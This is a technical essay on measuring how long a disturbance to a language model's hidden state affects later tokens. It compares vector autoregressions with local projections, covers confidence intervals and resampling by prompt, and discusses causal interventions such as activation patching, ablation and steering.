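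Stacking the states from all layers at one position would remove this difficulty, but it would still omit the earlier positions. Adding those positions as lags soon becomes impractical. Krishnamurthy gives a typical context of about 100,000 tokens. Each Llama 3 state has 4,096 numbers, so each lag needs about 17 million coefficients, and a linear model of the whole context would need about 1.7 trillion. Compressing the states first reduces the number of coefficients but may discard the part of the states that carries the effect.

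Hidden states may also violate the assumption of stationarity. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, trained a five-layer transformer on artificial sentences of 32 tokens. Each sentence was generated by a branching tree of hidden variables, in which higher variables governed longer stretches of the sentence. At position 1, the state could encode only the first token at any layer. At position 8, the third layer encoded a variable that summarized the first eight tokens. A single matrix for the step from one position to the next has to average over these different transitions.

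In the same model, the correlation between fourth-layer states fell in steps as the distance between them grew. Measured from the second-to-last position of the sentence, the contributions of three hidden variables vanished at distances of 2, 4 and 8 tokens, where the stretches they governed ended. A one-lag model would use only the correlation at distance 1, so it could not predict any of the later drops. A VAR computes its responses from such correlations, though they are not themselves effects of an intervention.

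The assumption matters less for an intervention. If an experimenter disturbs position 8 and compares runs at position 28, the two sets of runs only need to be alike apart from the disturbance.

### Why iteration forces exponential decay

Even a well-fitted linear map restricts the shape of the response. If A has a full set of eigenvectors, the response is a sum of terms of the form kλʰ⁻¹, one for each eigenvalue λ. When the map is stable, meaning every λ is smaller than 1 in absolute value, each term shrinks by its own constant factor per step, and at long distances the one that shrinks most slowly dominates. The response must therefore eventually decay exponentially, perhaps with oscillation. Adding lags does not change this, because a VAR with p lags is equivalent to a one-lag VAR in a longer vector that stacks p successive values.

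Suppose the true response at horizon h is h^(−0.6), a power law. It falls from 1 at horizon 1 to 0.66 at horizon 2, a loss of 34 per cent, but loses only 4 per cent between horizons 15 and 16. A model that applies the first ratio at every step predicts 0.66¹⁵, or 0.002, at horizon 16. The true value is 0.19, almost a hundred times larger.

With a more flexible model, the error appears at longer horizons. A sum of two exponentials can match this power law exactly at the first four horizons, but at horizon 16 it gives 0.08, which is off by a factor of about two. At horizon 64 it gives 0.0001, when the true value is 0.08. A map with thousands of eigenvalues could in principle follow the curve over any practical range of horizons. But there is little reason to expect a fit to one-step predictions to recover the right eigenvalues, and fitting the long horizons directly loses most of the advantage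 of iterating.

The transformer's design gives no particular reason to expect influence to decay exponentially. A layer that attended equally to all j positions so far would give each a weight of 1/j, so the first token's effect would fall tenfold between positions 10 and 100 and tenfold again by position 1,000. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves a related result for a fixed transformer. Changing one token alters the hidden state at a later position j, after layer ℓ, by at most a constant times (ln j)^(ℓ−1)/j. This is only an upper bound, so the effect may fall much faster, and the constant depends on the network and could be too large for the bound to matter in texts of ordinary length. Still, the bound falls far more slowly than an exponential, so it allows influence to last longer than any stable linear map would predict.

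The structure of text is another reason for doubt. Cagnetta and Acevedo note that correlations decay exponentially in a process whose next step depends only on its present state, but typically follow power laws in hierarchical structures such as grammars.

### Transformers described as autoregressions

Two recent works describe language models in terms from time-series analysis. Krishnamurthy calls them high-order nonlinear autoregressions, and Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, calls the transformer a special case of a nonlinear, time-varying vector autoregression (VAR). These descriptions are accurate, since attention's weighted sum resembles an autoregression whose coefficients depend on the states they multiply. Altering one state therefore changes both the value it contributes to later positions and the weight it receives there.

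Neither work estimates an impulse response. A language model is exactly a nonlinear autoregression of order 100,000, but the shared name does not justify using a linear VAR of order 1 to estimate one. Iterating a one-step model also creates an error when the coefficients vary across texts. Suppose that in half of all texts a disturbance keeps 0.9 of its size at each step, and in the other half it keeps 0.3. The average response is 0.6 after one step and 0.22 after eight, nearly all of it from the first group. Iterating the one-step average gives 0.6⁸, or 0.02, even if the experimenter measured that average perfectly. A direct comparison at the eighth step would find the 0.22.

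Bai also identifies next-token prediction with Granger causality, another idea from econometrics. One series Granger-causes a second if the first's past improves forecasts of the second beyond what the second's own past allows. Bai distinguishes this from the effect of an intervention, and the difference is extreme for hidden states. The text so far completely determines a hidden state, so the state adds nothing to a forecast that already makes perfect use of that text. A Granger test would therefore find no effect, even though altering the state might change everything the model writes next.

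### What researchers have measured so far

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have estimated local projections or VAR impulse responses, under those names, on a language model's hidden states. Several have fitted one-step linear maps for other purposes, mostly using dynamic mode decomposition, a technique from fluid mechanics. As *ReLaX* (2025) explains in applying it to reasoning models, the researcher puts successive states in the columns of one matrix and the state that follows each in the columns of another, then uses least squares to find the linear map that best turns the first matrix into the second. *ReLaX* warns that in complex systems the method often produces spurious eigenvalues, each of which would add a spurious rate of decay to an impulse response.

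*DMDIntel* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) fits such a map to the states that a model computes while reading a sentence, and uses the map's main patterns to rank the input words by their importance for classifying it. The paper also tries a version with several lags. It tests the ranking by comparing it with one written by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which provides no evidence on whether the map can predict the effect of a disturbance. The sentences have at most 100 tokens, while the states typically have thousands of entries. With so few steps to fit, a matrix can often reproduce every step of one sentence perfectly and be useless for the next. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026) is less relevant, because its map describes the embeddings of the tokens in a response, not the internal states.

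Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, come closest to fitting a VAR. They compressed one hidden state from the end of each sentence in a model's written reasoning, then fitted a system that switches between a few linear maps. This system predicted the next sentence's state better than a single linear autoregression did, which is evidence against using one matrix A throughout, at least from sentence to sentence.

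The researchers also compared iterated and direct estimates, but only for the labels that indicate which map applies. If the next label depends only on the present one, squaring the table of one-step transition probabilities should give the two-step table. In models trained for reasoning, the squared table matched the directly counted one more closely than it did after the researchers shuffled the labels. This is weak evidence, because a shuffled sequence has no memory and so should also satisfy the relation, apart from sampling noise. A more informative test checked whether adding the label before last improved the transition model enough to justify the extra parameters. For most runs of the reasoning models, it did not.

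The average figures in the fitted tables imply that the influence of the current label halves about every seven sentences for the reasoning version of Llama-8B and about every three for the ordinary version. Only the one-step probabilities come from counting transitions, and the steady halving is a result of iterating them. Nobody has checked whether it holds at a distance of twenty or thirty sentences, but a researcher could test this by counting the transitions at those distances too.

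*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) measures responses directly. It trains a network on sequences of symbols from an algebraic task, alters an activation at position 64 in 1,024 test sequences, and records the outputs at positions 64, 72, 96 and 100. This is essentially a local projection, but the plotted result averages the four positions, so it does not show how the effect changes with distance. The paper also disturbs two positions at once and subtracts the sum of their separate effects from the combined effect. In a linear system the difference would be zero, so this is a useful check before fitting a linear map.

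*Transformer Field Theory* (2026) treats an activation patch as an impulse and formally defines a response function from the patched position and layer to every later layer and token. The function is a slope, defined for infinitely small disturbances, so a full-sized patch may have a quite different effect.

Anthropic has used a related slope to find the internal patterns that make its Claude models more likely to say a given word "at some point in the future". This score combines the effects at all distances, so a pattern with a strong effect on the next token could score the same as one with a weak effect spread over the next fifty. Telling them apart would require a separate estimate at each distance. Xiang's comparison of two prompts followed by the same text does measure each distance separately, but it changes the prompt rather than one hidden state.

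## Sampling error, confidence intervals and the reported horizon

A separate comparison at each horizon gives the right answer on average, but a single experiment uses a limited number of prompts and sampled texts, so repeating it with new ones would produce a somewhat different curve. The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of that variation. Researchers use it to draw a confidence interval, usually the estimate plus or minus 1.64 standard errors for 90 per cent confidence, or 1.96 for 95 per cent. An interval's coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true response. A 90 per cent interval with a coverage of 40 per cent makes a result look far more certain than it is.

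### Bias against variance

An estimator's bias is how far its estimates are from the true value on average, and its variance is how widely they scatter from sample to sample. Li, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2022), in *Local Projections vs. VARs*, measured both on artificial data with known true responses. They generated the data from a statistical model of 207 quarterly series on the US economy from 1959 to 2014, in which six hidden factors drive all the series. They drew 6,000 random sets of five series from the model, half for studying interest-rate shocks and half for government spending. For each set, they simulated 5,000 samples of 200 quarters and estimated the responses with local projections and with vector autoregressions (VARs), using four lags in both.

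Up to horizon 4, the two methods gave nearly the same results. At longer horizons, the local projections had a median bias close to zero, but their estimates varied widely. The VAR estimates varied less and less as the horizon grew, but they had a larger bias at horizons moderately beyond the lag length. A researcher would usually prefer local projections there only if they weighted squared bias at least four times as heavily as variance.

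Mean squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, is the squared bias plus the variance, so it weights the two equally. Suppose a local projection has no bias and a standard error of 0.10, while a VAR has a bias of 0.08 and a standard error of 0.04. Their mean squared errors are 0.0100 and 0.0080, so the VAR is more accurate. But because its 90 per cent interval is narrow and centred in the wrong place, the interval contains the true response only 36 per cent of the time.

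Four times as much data would halve both standard errors and leave the VAR's bias unchanged. The mean squared errors would be 0.0025 and 0.0068, and the VAR interval's coverage would fall to about 1 per cent. Macroeconomists would have to wait more than a century for that much data, but someone studying a language model can often run more prompts, and so has little reason to accept bias in return for lower variance.

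### Why local projections tolerate a wrong model

*Double Robustness of Local Projections and Some Unpleasant VARithmetic* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, 2024) explains why local projections have so little bias. It considers data that a VAR describes well but not perfectly, because the VAR omits small delayed effects of old shocks. This error in the assumed model is called misspecification.

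A local projection relies on two predictions from the past. One, γ, is the past's contribution to the later outcome y. The other, ν, is the value of x that the past would lead one to expect, so x − ν is the surprise. The estimated response is the β that satisfies

E[(yₜ₊ₕ − βxₜ − γ)(xₜ − ν)] = 0.

If γ₀ and ν₀ are the correct predictions, then at the true β the left side equals

E[(γ₀ − γ)(ν₀ − ν)].

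The two mistakes affect the estimate only through their product. If either prediction is right, the product is zero and the regression recovers the true response, which is why this is called "double robustness". If both are slightly wrong, the product is much smaller than either mistake.

With 10,000 observations and variables scaled so that the standard error is about 0.01, if both predictions are off by 0.05, the bias of the local projection is at most about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. That is a quarter of a standard error, so a 90 per cent interval still covers the true value about 89 per cent of the time. In a VAR, the omitted terms distort the one-step coefficients, and the formula used to iterate them is no longer exact. The resulting bias is roughly proportional to the error itself, so it could be around 0.05, or five standard errors.

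For a sample of size T, the local projection's interval has correct coverage in the limit if the misspecification shrinks faster than T^(−1/4). A VAR interval generally has correct coverage only if the misspecification shrinks faster than T^(−1/2). When the misspecification shrinks at a rate between these two, standard tests are certain to detect it in a large enough sample, but the local projection's interval is still reliable.

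This protection requires the regression to include the recent lags that strongly predict either x or y, a practice called lag augmentation. Without them, one or both mistakes may be large. Lag augmentation also helps with data that drift or trend, because the surprise x − ν does not drift even when x does. It simplifies the standard errors as well. The regression errors for neighboring dates are correlated, since yₜ₊₂₀ and yₜ₊₂₁ depend on mostly the same later shocks. But the precision of the estimate depends on each error multiplied by that date's surprise, and these products are uncorrelated if surprises at different dates are unrelated. Montiel Olea and colleagues therefore recommend standard errors that allow for unequal variances, without the usual correction for correlation over time.

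The argument is simpler when an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to disturb a hidden state. The expected value of x is then exactly one half regardless of the text, so ν has no error and the product is zero even if the researcher predicts the later text badly. A regression on naturally occurring differences between hidden states lacks this guarantee, because the researcher has to model how the earlier text produced those differences.

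### No free lunch

A VAR with few lags often has much narrower intervals than a local projection. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that this precision always carries a risk. Let m be the share of the VAR's error variance that comes from misspecification, and let r be the VAR's standard error divided by the local projection's. The largest possible bias, in units of the VAR's standard error, is

√(Tm) × √(1/r² − 1).

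With 100 observations, a misspecification share of 1 per cent and r = 0.4, this bias comes to 2.29. A 90 per cent interval with that much bias covers the true value only about 26 per cent of the time. If r is 0.5, which is typical of applied work, the worst-case coverage is still below 48 per cent. The only way to guarantee a small bias is to bring r close to 1, by adding lags until the VAR's interval is as wide as the local projection's.

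The worst-case bias, measured in standard errors, grows with the sample size. If the misspecification share stays at 1 per cent but the sample grows to 10,000, the formula allows a bias of 23 standard errors. This matters for a one-step map fitted to hidden states, because a researcher can easily collect thousands of observations and get a very small standard error around a wrong curve.

These worst cases are plausible, and tests often fail to detect them. In the example with 100 observations, a 10 per cent level test comparing the two methods' estimates would detect the problem only 26 per cent of the time. A researcher could instead widen the VAR's interval to allow for the possible bias, but unless the assumed misspecification is very small, the widened interval is about as wide as the local projection's or wider.

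Montiel Olea and colleagues also ran a simulation based on a standard model of the US economy, with 5,000 samples of 240 quarters. They chose the lag length with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra coefficients, and this typically gave two lags. The coverage of nominal 90 per cent VAR intervals then fell far below 90 per cent at all but the shortest horizons, while that of the local projection intervals stayed close to it. Using four or eight lags improved the VAR's coverage up to horizon 4 or 8 respectively, but made its intervals about as wide as the local projection's at those horizons.

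The team's 2025 primer repeated the comparison on 400 artificial economies. In a clear majority of them, VAR intervals with AIC-chosen lags contained the true value less than 80 per cent of the time at every horizon beyond 2. Local projections did much better, although at long horizons in economies with persistent trends, only the bootstrap version, which estimates uncertainty by recomputing the result on many artificial or resampled datasets, worked well.

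The primer recommends local projections, or VARs with enough lags that their intervals nearly match those from local projections. The regression should include the variables needed to isolate the shock, several lags of the outcome and of the disturbed variable, and any other strong predictors of either. Researchers can report point estimates from a short-lag VAR, which are often accurate, but should not rely on its intervals.

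Local projections have their own bias in short samples. According to the primer, Herbst and Johannsen (2024) found that when the data are persistent, local projections tend to make effects look shorter-lived than they are. Their proposed correction increases the variance and does not remove all of the bias, but Montiel Olea and colleagues still advise using it because low bias is the reason to choose local projections. This bias comes from fitting a regression to one short, persistent series. Averaging the difference between disturbed and undisturbed runs over independently drawn prompts avoids it, because that average is unbiased for any number of prompts.

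### The case for VARs and smoother curves

Baumeister (2025) argues in a published reply to the primer, *Discussion of "Local Projections or VARs?"*, that the comparison is unfair to VARs because it gives both methods the same number of lags. Baumeister cites Ludwig's (2024) result that a local projection with p lags exactly reproduces a series of VAR forecasts in which the VAR gains one lag with each extra step of the horizon. At long horizons, a local projection is therefore equivalent to a much larger VAR. Baumeister says the supposed trade-off between bias and variance disappears once the two models have the same number of coefficients.

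Baumeister reran the simulation of the US economy with 16, 20 and 24 lags. The VAR intervals had better coverage than the local projection intervals at every horizon, and were similarly wide up to the lag length and narrower beyond it. This is good evidence that long VARs should be used more, but it comes from one shock in one model economy. The long lags also put the local projections at somewhat of a disadvantage, because with 24 lags of four variables, each regression estimates almost 100 coefficients from about 200 quarters of data. The primer's procedure would normally select far fewer lags.

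The two sides agree that a VAR with few lags is unreliable well beyond its lag length. In Baumeister's example, a monthly VAR with 12 lags implied that a rise in interest rates lowers industrial production for at least eight years. With 60 lags, the effect was statistically insignificant after nine months. Baumeister advises choosing at least as many lags as the longest horizon of interest and using prior knowledge to keep the estimates stable.

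Some of that knowledge has no counterpart in language models. Baumeister points out that economists have good reason to expect that monetary policy won't affect growth five years later. Nobody has a similar reason to assume that a hidden state won't affect the output 500 tokens later, since the model might store a name and not use it until then.

Jordà (2025), in *Comment*, agrees with nearly all of the primer's recommendations but objects to treating VARs and local projections as rivals. Jordà says VARs are for checking whether an economic theory reproduces the dynamics seen in data, while local projections estimate the average effect of an intervention, much as a clinical trial does. Experiments on hidden states also estimate the average effect of an intervention.

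When the team presented the primer at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Gabriel Chodorow-Reich asked why the primer advises against using the AIC to choose lags for VARs but recommends it for local projections, according to the bureau's summary. One answer is that local projections are doubly robust. The AIC tends to find strong predictors and miss weak ones, which is good enough for a local projection but not for a VAR.

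Another way to reduce variance is shrinkage, which pulls estimates toward a pattern that seems plausible in advance. Penalized local projections pull the response curve toward a smooth quadratic, and Bayesian VARs pull the coefficients toward simple dynamics. In the 6,000 economies of Li and colleagues, one of these two methods was usually the best choice unless the researcher cared overwhelmingly about bias. Penalized local projections did best at short horizons, and Bayesian VARs were best or competitive at longer ones. When the data were very persistent, the Bayesian results at long horizons depended heavily on the assumed pattern. In the primer's simulations, the intervals from both methods contained the true response far too rarely.

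Smoothing would be especially risky in a search for planning. Suppose a disturbance at the start of a line of verse changes the rhyme probability by 0.3 at horizon 12 and has no effect at other horizons. A five-token moving average turns this into an effect of 0.06 at each of horizons 10 to 14, so horizon 12 no longer stands out. Smoothing is more defensible for describing an effect that fades gradually, provided the researcher also plots the unsmoothed estimates.

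### Resampling by prompt

For language models, the largest threat to honest intervals is often the way researchers count observations. Suppose an experimenter disturbs 50 positions in each of 100 prompts and treats the results as 5,000 independent measurements. Responses within one prompt resemble each other, because they share a topic, a style and much of the same text. If the correlation between any two responses from the same prompt is ρ, and there are k responses per prompt, the true variance of the average is larger than the naive one by a factor of

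1 + (k − 1)ρ.

With k = 50 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 10.8. The 5,000 measurements carry as much information as about 460 independent ones, and the naive standard error is too small by a factor of 3.3. A nominal 95 per cent interval then contains the true value only 45 per cent of the time.

The simple standard errors that economists use for local projections do not account for correlation among responses from the same prompt, even if the experimenter randomizes the disturbance separately at every position. They assume that the products of surprise and regression error are uncorrelated with one another. That assumption fails if one prompt is unusually sensitive to the disturbance, because all 50 of its responses will tend to be too large together.

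A bootstrap over prompts solves it. The researcher draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and keeps every position and continuation belonging to each chosen prompt. The researcher then recomputes the entire response curve, repeats the procedure perhaps 2,000 times, and uses the spread of the curves to measure uncertainty. Xiang compares pairs of prompts and so resamples whole pairs. If a researcher made the prompts by filling in a few templates, the templates are the units to resample, and ten templates provide much less evidence than a hundred.

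The same reasoning helps in deciding how to spend computing time. With N prompts and k paired samples from each, the variance of the average response is

V₁/N + V₂/(Nk),

where V₁ is the variance of the true response between prompts and V₂ is the variance that sampling adds to one pair. Let V₁ be 0.04 and V₂ be 0.20. With 100 prompts, one pair per prompt gives a standard error of 0.049, and ten pairs reduce it to 0.024. No number of additional pairs could bring it below 0.020. Using 400 prompts with one pair each also gives 0.024, with 400 pairs instead of 1,000.

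The formula assumes that the researcher wants to generalize to other prompts of the same kind. If the question concerns only the 100 prompts in the study, V₁ drops out and more samples per prompt will reduce the error indefinitely. Many papers don't specify which case applies, and the intervals can differ greatly.

### Many horizons at once

A response curve has an estimate at each horizon, and each 95 per cent interval has a 5 per cent chance of missing the true value. If a disturbance has no effect and the errors at 50 horizons are independent, the chance that at least one interval excludes zero is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Errors at neighboring horizons are usually correlated, which lowers this chance but rarely makes it small.

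A simultaneous band is wide enough to contain the whole true curve 95 per cent of the time. The simplest method divides the 5 per cent error rate equally among the 50 horizons, so the band extends 3.29 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. This is wider than necessary if the errors are correlated. Bootstrapping over prompts can give a narrower band. For each resampled curve, the researcher subtracts the original curve, divides by the standard error at each horizon, and records the largest absolute value. The 95th percentile of these values replaces 1.96. It usually lies between 1.96 and 3.29, depending on how strongly the errors are correlated.

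The researcher needs a simultaneous confidence band to claim that a response "stays positive for 50 tokens" or "has a second peak near the rhyme". If the hypothesis concerns one horizon chosen in advance, such as the position of the rhyme word, the ordinary confidence interval at that horizon is enough.

Montiel Olea and colleagues show that a short-lag VAR's joint confidence region for several horizons can also have very low coverage, as can its confidence interval for the sum of the responses over many horizons.

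### Noise that looks like lasting influence

Noise also inflates squared distances between hidden states, and at long horizons this bias can change the apparent shape of the whole curve.

Suppose the true difference between two runs at horizon h, in one coordinate, is d = h^(−0.6). Each continuation adds independent noise with variance v to the measured difference. The average over n continuations then has an expected square of

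d² + v/n.

With v = 0.08 and n = 8, the extra term is 0.01. At horizon 10, the square root of the total is 0.27, close to the true difference of 0.25. At horizon 100, it is 0.12 against a true difference of 0.06, and at horizon 1,000 it is 0.10 against 0.016. The measured curve therefore levels off near 0.10, which looks like a permanent trace of the disturbance. A power law fitted between horizons 100 and 1,000 would have an exponent of 0.07 instead of 0.6.

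The correction that Xiang uses, multiplying differences from separate continuations, removes the bias because their noise is unrelated, so the expected product is exactly d². With D for the measured difference in each continuation, the average product over all pairs equals

[(ΣD)² − ΣD²] / [n(n − 1)],

so the researcher only needs to store the sum and the sum of squares. Xiang had not saved the necessary products in some earlier runs, on hand-written prompts, and warns that their estimated decay at late positions is too slow as a result.

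The method works only if the continuations are independent. Two passages from the same article may shift the difference in the same direction, which would inflate the product. The estimate can be negative when the true difference is near zero. Negative values have to stay in the average, since discarding them would bring back the upward bias.

The same correction applies to the average squared response over prompts. A researcher can measure each prompt's free-running response twice, with separate random draws, and multiply the two measurements instead of squaring one.

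### The last significant position

The last horizon at which a response curve shows a statistically significant effect depends on the size of the experiment as much as on the model, so it does not by itself measure how far ahead the model's states matter.

Suppose the true response is h^(−0.6) and the cutoff for significance is two standard errors. Ignoring random fluctuations, the effect is significant until h^(−0.6) falls to twice the standard error s, which happens at

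h = (2s)^(−1/0.6).

| Standard error | Horizon where the response equals two standard errors | True response at horizon 16 | Typical 95 per cent interval at horizon 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 15 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 46 | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.29 |
| 0.025 | 147 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.24 |

Halving the standard error, which takes about four times as many prompts, moves the reported horizon from about 15 tokens to 46 with no change in the model. Another halving moves it to 147. The reported horizon grows without limit as prompts are added, because a power law never reaches zero. Two laboratories studying the same model could report horizons that differ tenfold because one used sixteen times as many prompts.

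Sampling error also distorts comparisons between models. If one model's text is more variable, its standard errors will be larger and its reported horizon shorter, even if the two models' response curves are identical.

Random error can also inflate the reported horizon when a researcher tests many horizons. Suppose a disturbance has no effect beyond the first few tokens, and the researcher tests 200 horizons with independent errors. About one estimate in 22 will exceed two standard errors by chance, and the last of these will fall, on average, around horizon 179. With 1,000 horizons, it would fall around 979. A simultaneous confidence band prevents most of these false positives, but the reported horizon would still depend on the sample size.

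A non-significant result is also only weak evidence that there is no effect. In the first row of the table, a typical confidence interval at horizon 16 includes both zero and twice the true response.

The most useful alternative is to report the estimated effect at a few horizons chosen before the experiment, such as 1, 4, 16 and 64, with an interval for each. In the example, the true values are 1.00, 0.44, 0.19 and 0.08. A larger experiment narrows the intervals but doesn't systematically move them. Four intervals that hold jointly extend only about 2.5 standard errors on each side, compared with 3.29 for 50 horizons. Spacing the horizons by a constant ratio also makes it easier to distinguish a power law from an exponential decay.

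The researcher can add up or average the response over a preset range, such as tokens 11 to 50. This reduces noise, though positive and negative effects may cancel. Jordà recommends a related summary for economics, the cumulative response ratio, which divides the total response of the outcome by the total movement in the policy that caused it. For example, a rise in government spending usually leads to more spending in later quarters, so the ordinary response mixes the effect of the first rise with the effects of later ones. The ratio would be useful for comparing steering vectors that stay on for different numbers of tokens, since it gives the effect per unit of steering.

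Researchers who want a single distance can report the horizon at which the response falls to a stated fraction of its initial value. For h^(−0.6), the response falls to one half at about 3 tokens and one tenth at about 46, regardless of the number of prompts. Bootstrapping over prompts gives a confidence interval for this distance. If the response dips and then recovers, as it might at a rhyme, the full curve is better because a single distance would hide the recovery.

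Averaging over windows of tokens requires care in choosing which position labels each window. Xiang used 16-token windows and found that labelling each by its last token instead of its centre raised the fitted decay exponents by 0.05 to 0.10.

Chodorow-Reich suggested that economists also publish scatter plots of the shocks and outcomes behind each estimated response. For a language model, a plot of every prompt's response at a preset horizon would show whether an average of 0.19 comes from similar effects in most prompts or very large effects in a few.

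## When a response can be attributed to the state

Even a precisely estimated response curve may not measure the state's effect on later outputs. If a hidden state and a later word both depend on the prompt, they will vary together even if the state has no effect on the word. Collecting more data narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove this confounding. Identification means ruling out such a common cause as the explanation, by assumption or by experiment. Economists rely mostly on assumptions, while language model researchers can run experiments, though these can also mislead.

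### Identified shocks in economics

Central banks cut interest rates when they expect a recession, so a simple regression of later output on today's interest rate might suggest that rate cuts cause recessions. Nakamura and Steinsson, in *Identification in Macroeconomics*, point out that the Federal Reserve employs hundreds of economists to tie its policy as closely as possible to the condition of the economy. Only a small part of the movement in interest rates is unrelated to other causes of later output, and economists call that part an identified shock.

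Researchers usually predict the interest rate from control variables, such as output and inflation, and treat the unpredicted remainder as the shock. This works only if the controls cover everything that influenced the central bank and also affects the outcome.

Recursive ordering is an assumption about timing. In a common version, the central bank responds to output and inflation within the quarter, but they respond to the bank only in later quarters. The researcher can then safely control for the current quarter's output and inflation. If firms cut production within weeks of a surprise rate rise, controlling for output removes part of the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

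Invertibility is the assumption that the true shock can be recovered from present and past values of the observed series. It fails when the bank acts on information missing from the data. Li and colleagues measured how close their simulated economies came to meeting this assumption, using the share of the shock's variance that the observed series could explain. The share was below 47 per cent in 90 per cent of the economies.

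An instrument, or proxy, is a variable that moves with the shock but is unrelated to the outcome's other causes. One example is the change in an asset price in a short window around a policy announcement, when little else is likely to have moved the price. Ramey's *Macroeconomic Shocks and Their Propagation* covers these methods and several others, including the narrative approach, which uses historical records to find policy changes made for unrelated reasons.

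The choice between local projections and VARs does not determine whether a response can be attributed to the state. Montiel Olea and colleagues stress that researchers can use any of these identification schemes with either method. Running a local projection on recorded hidden states therefore does not make the result causal.

### The same problem in a language model

Suppose a set of prompts covers two equally common topics, sailing and cooking, and a hidden state after the prompt encodes the topic. Twenty tokens later, the word "harbor" appears with probability 0.6 in the sailing texts and 0.1 in the cooking texts. The model gets the topic by attending back to the prompt and does not use that hidden state.

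A probe on that state can predict "harbor" when the topic is sailing and its absence when the topic is cooking. It is right in 60 per cent of the sailing texts and 90 per cent of the cooking texts, or 75 per cent overall. The word appears in 35 per cent of all texts, so the probe clearly beats the 65 per cent accuracy of always predicting its absence. A regression of the word's presence on the encoded topic gives a slope of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which looks like a large response at horizon 20. But if an experimenter replaces the state in a sailing text with one from a cooking text, the probability of "harbor" stays at 0.6, so the true response is zero.

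Control variables help little here. If the researcher labels topics with a keyword search that is 80 per cent accurate and adds the label to the regression, the slope on the state is still 0.5, because the state tracks the topic better than the label does. A perfect label would leave no variation in the state to study.

The difficulty is general, because a hidden state is a fixed function of the text so far. Controlling for the full text would leave no variation in the state to serve as a shock, so any variation that remains comes from information about the text that the controls omit, which may also affect later words. The known order of computation in a transformer rules out any effect of a later word on an earlier state, but the prompt comes before both and could still be a common cause.

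Once the model has computed its probabilities, the software draws the next token from them at random, so comparing continuations after different draws identifies the effect of the written token. But the draw is a poor instrument for estimating the effect of a single hidden state, because a different token changes the keys and values at every layer of its position, and these can affect later words without passing through that state.

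### Setting the state and rerunning

Experimenters can avoid the common-cause problem by changing one hidden state and rerunning the model. The prompt is identical in both runs, so the topic cannot explain a difference between them. The four main ways to intervene each identify something slightly different.

**Activation patching** inserts a state from a donor run into a recipient run and leaves the rest of the recipient's context in place. Comparing the later outcomes with those of the unaltered recipient run identifies the effect of that particular donor state.

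What a patch tests depends on its direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes a clean prompt, which produces the behavior of interest, from a corrupted prompt, which does not. Inserting a clean state into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behavior. Inserting a corrupted state into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the clean state it replaces is necessary for the behavior.

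*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two effects differ by an interaction term, which measures how much the effect of the patched component depends on the rest of the model. The difference can be large. In one task, GPT-2 had to finish a sentence with the correct one of two names, and the researchers measured the gap between the names' logits. Restoring the output of one attention head (one of several attention units that work in parallel within a layer) in the corrupted run widened the gap by 2.58. Removing the same head's output from the clean run narrowed it by only 0.29.

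**Ablation** replaces a state with something meant to carry no relevant information, such as zeros, an average over many texts, or the state from an unrelated text. It measures the effect of switching from the actual value to that substitute, and the substitute may not be neutral. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places every substitute on a scale where +1 is the actual value, −1 is the value from a matched prompt of the opposite class, and 0 is the midpoint.

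Suppose one coordinate of a state is 10 in sailing texts and 6 in cooking texts, with a neutral value of 8. Setting the coordinate to zero in a sailing text is a dose of −4 on this scale, which moves it far past its value in an ordinary cooking text. The same change in a cooking text is a dose of +4, which exaggerates the topic the experimenter meant to erase.

**Steering** adds a chosen vector to the state, which shows how the model responds to a change of that size in that direction. A strong response shows that later computation is sensitive to the direction, but not that the model produces such a state in ordinary use.

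**Path patching** measures a state's effect through a single route. The experimenter disturbs the state, saves the change in what it sends to one receiver (for example, the value that position t + 20 reads from position t at layer 22), and inserts only that change into an otherwise undisturbed run. The fixed-text response is a coarser version of the same idea, since it blocks the route through written words and leaves open every route through the cache.

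Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, provide an unusually clear case of an effect that can be attributed to the state. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves in a puzzle and write down the position after each one. The position includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token recording this bit, they edited the layer-12 state to encode the opposite value but left the written token unchanged.

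In the two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited value 80 and 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for control edits in other directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the prediction changed to match, which is hard to explain as a simple push toward one answer. In one version, when the model wrote its own continuation, it also followed the edited value at each of the next three steps about 86 per cent of the time.

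To find how the edit affected the prediction, the researchers blocked individual attention links between the edited token and the position where the model predicts the next bit. In one version, blocking a single link removed 94 per cent of the effect. In the other, it took four links to remove 69 per cent. The experiment shows what good evidence looks like, but it doesn't show how often ordinary text depends on such a state, because the models had been trained to write this information down.

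### Unnatural states

An intervention can put the model in a state that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and outside the circle, although both original states were natural. The researchers also found that three common intervention methods produced states outside the natural range.

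Some departures are harmless because they do not affect later layers. Others activate computations that the model never uses on real text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a patch can produce the expected answer through such a computation. The patch takes a difference along a direction that does not affect later layers and transfers it to a normally dormant direction that does.

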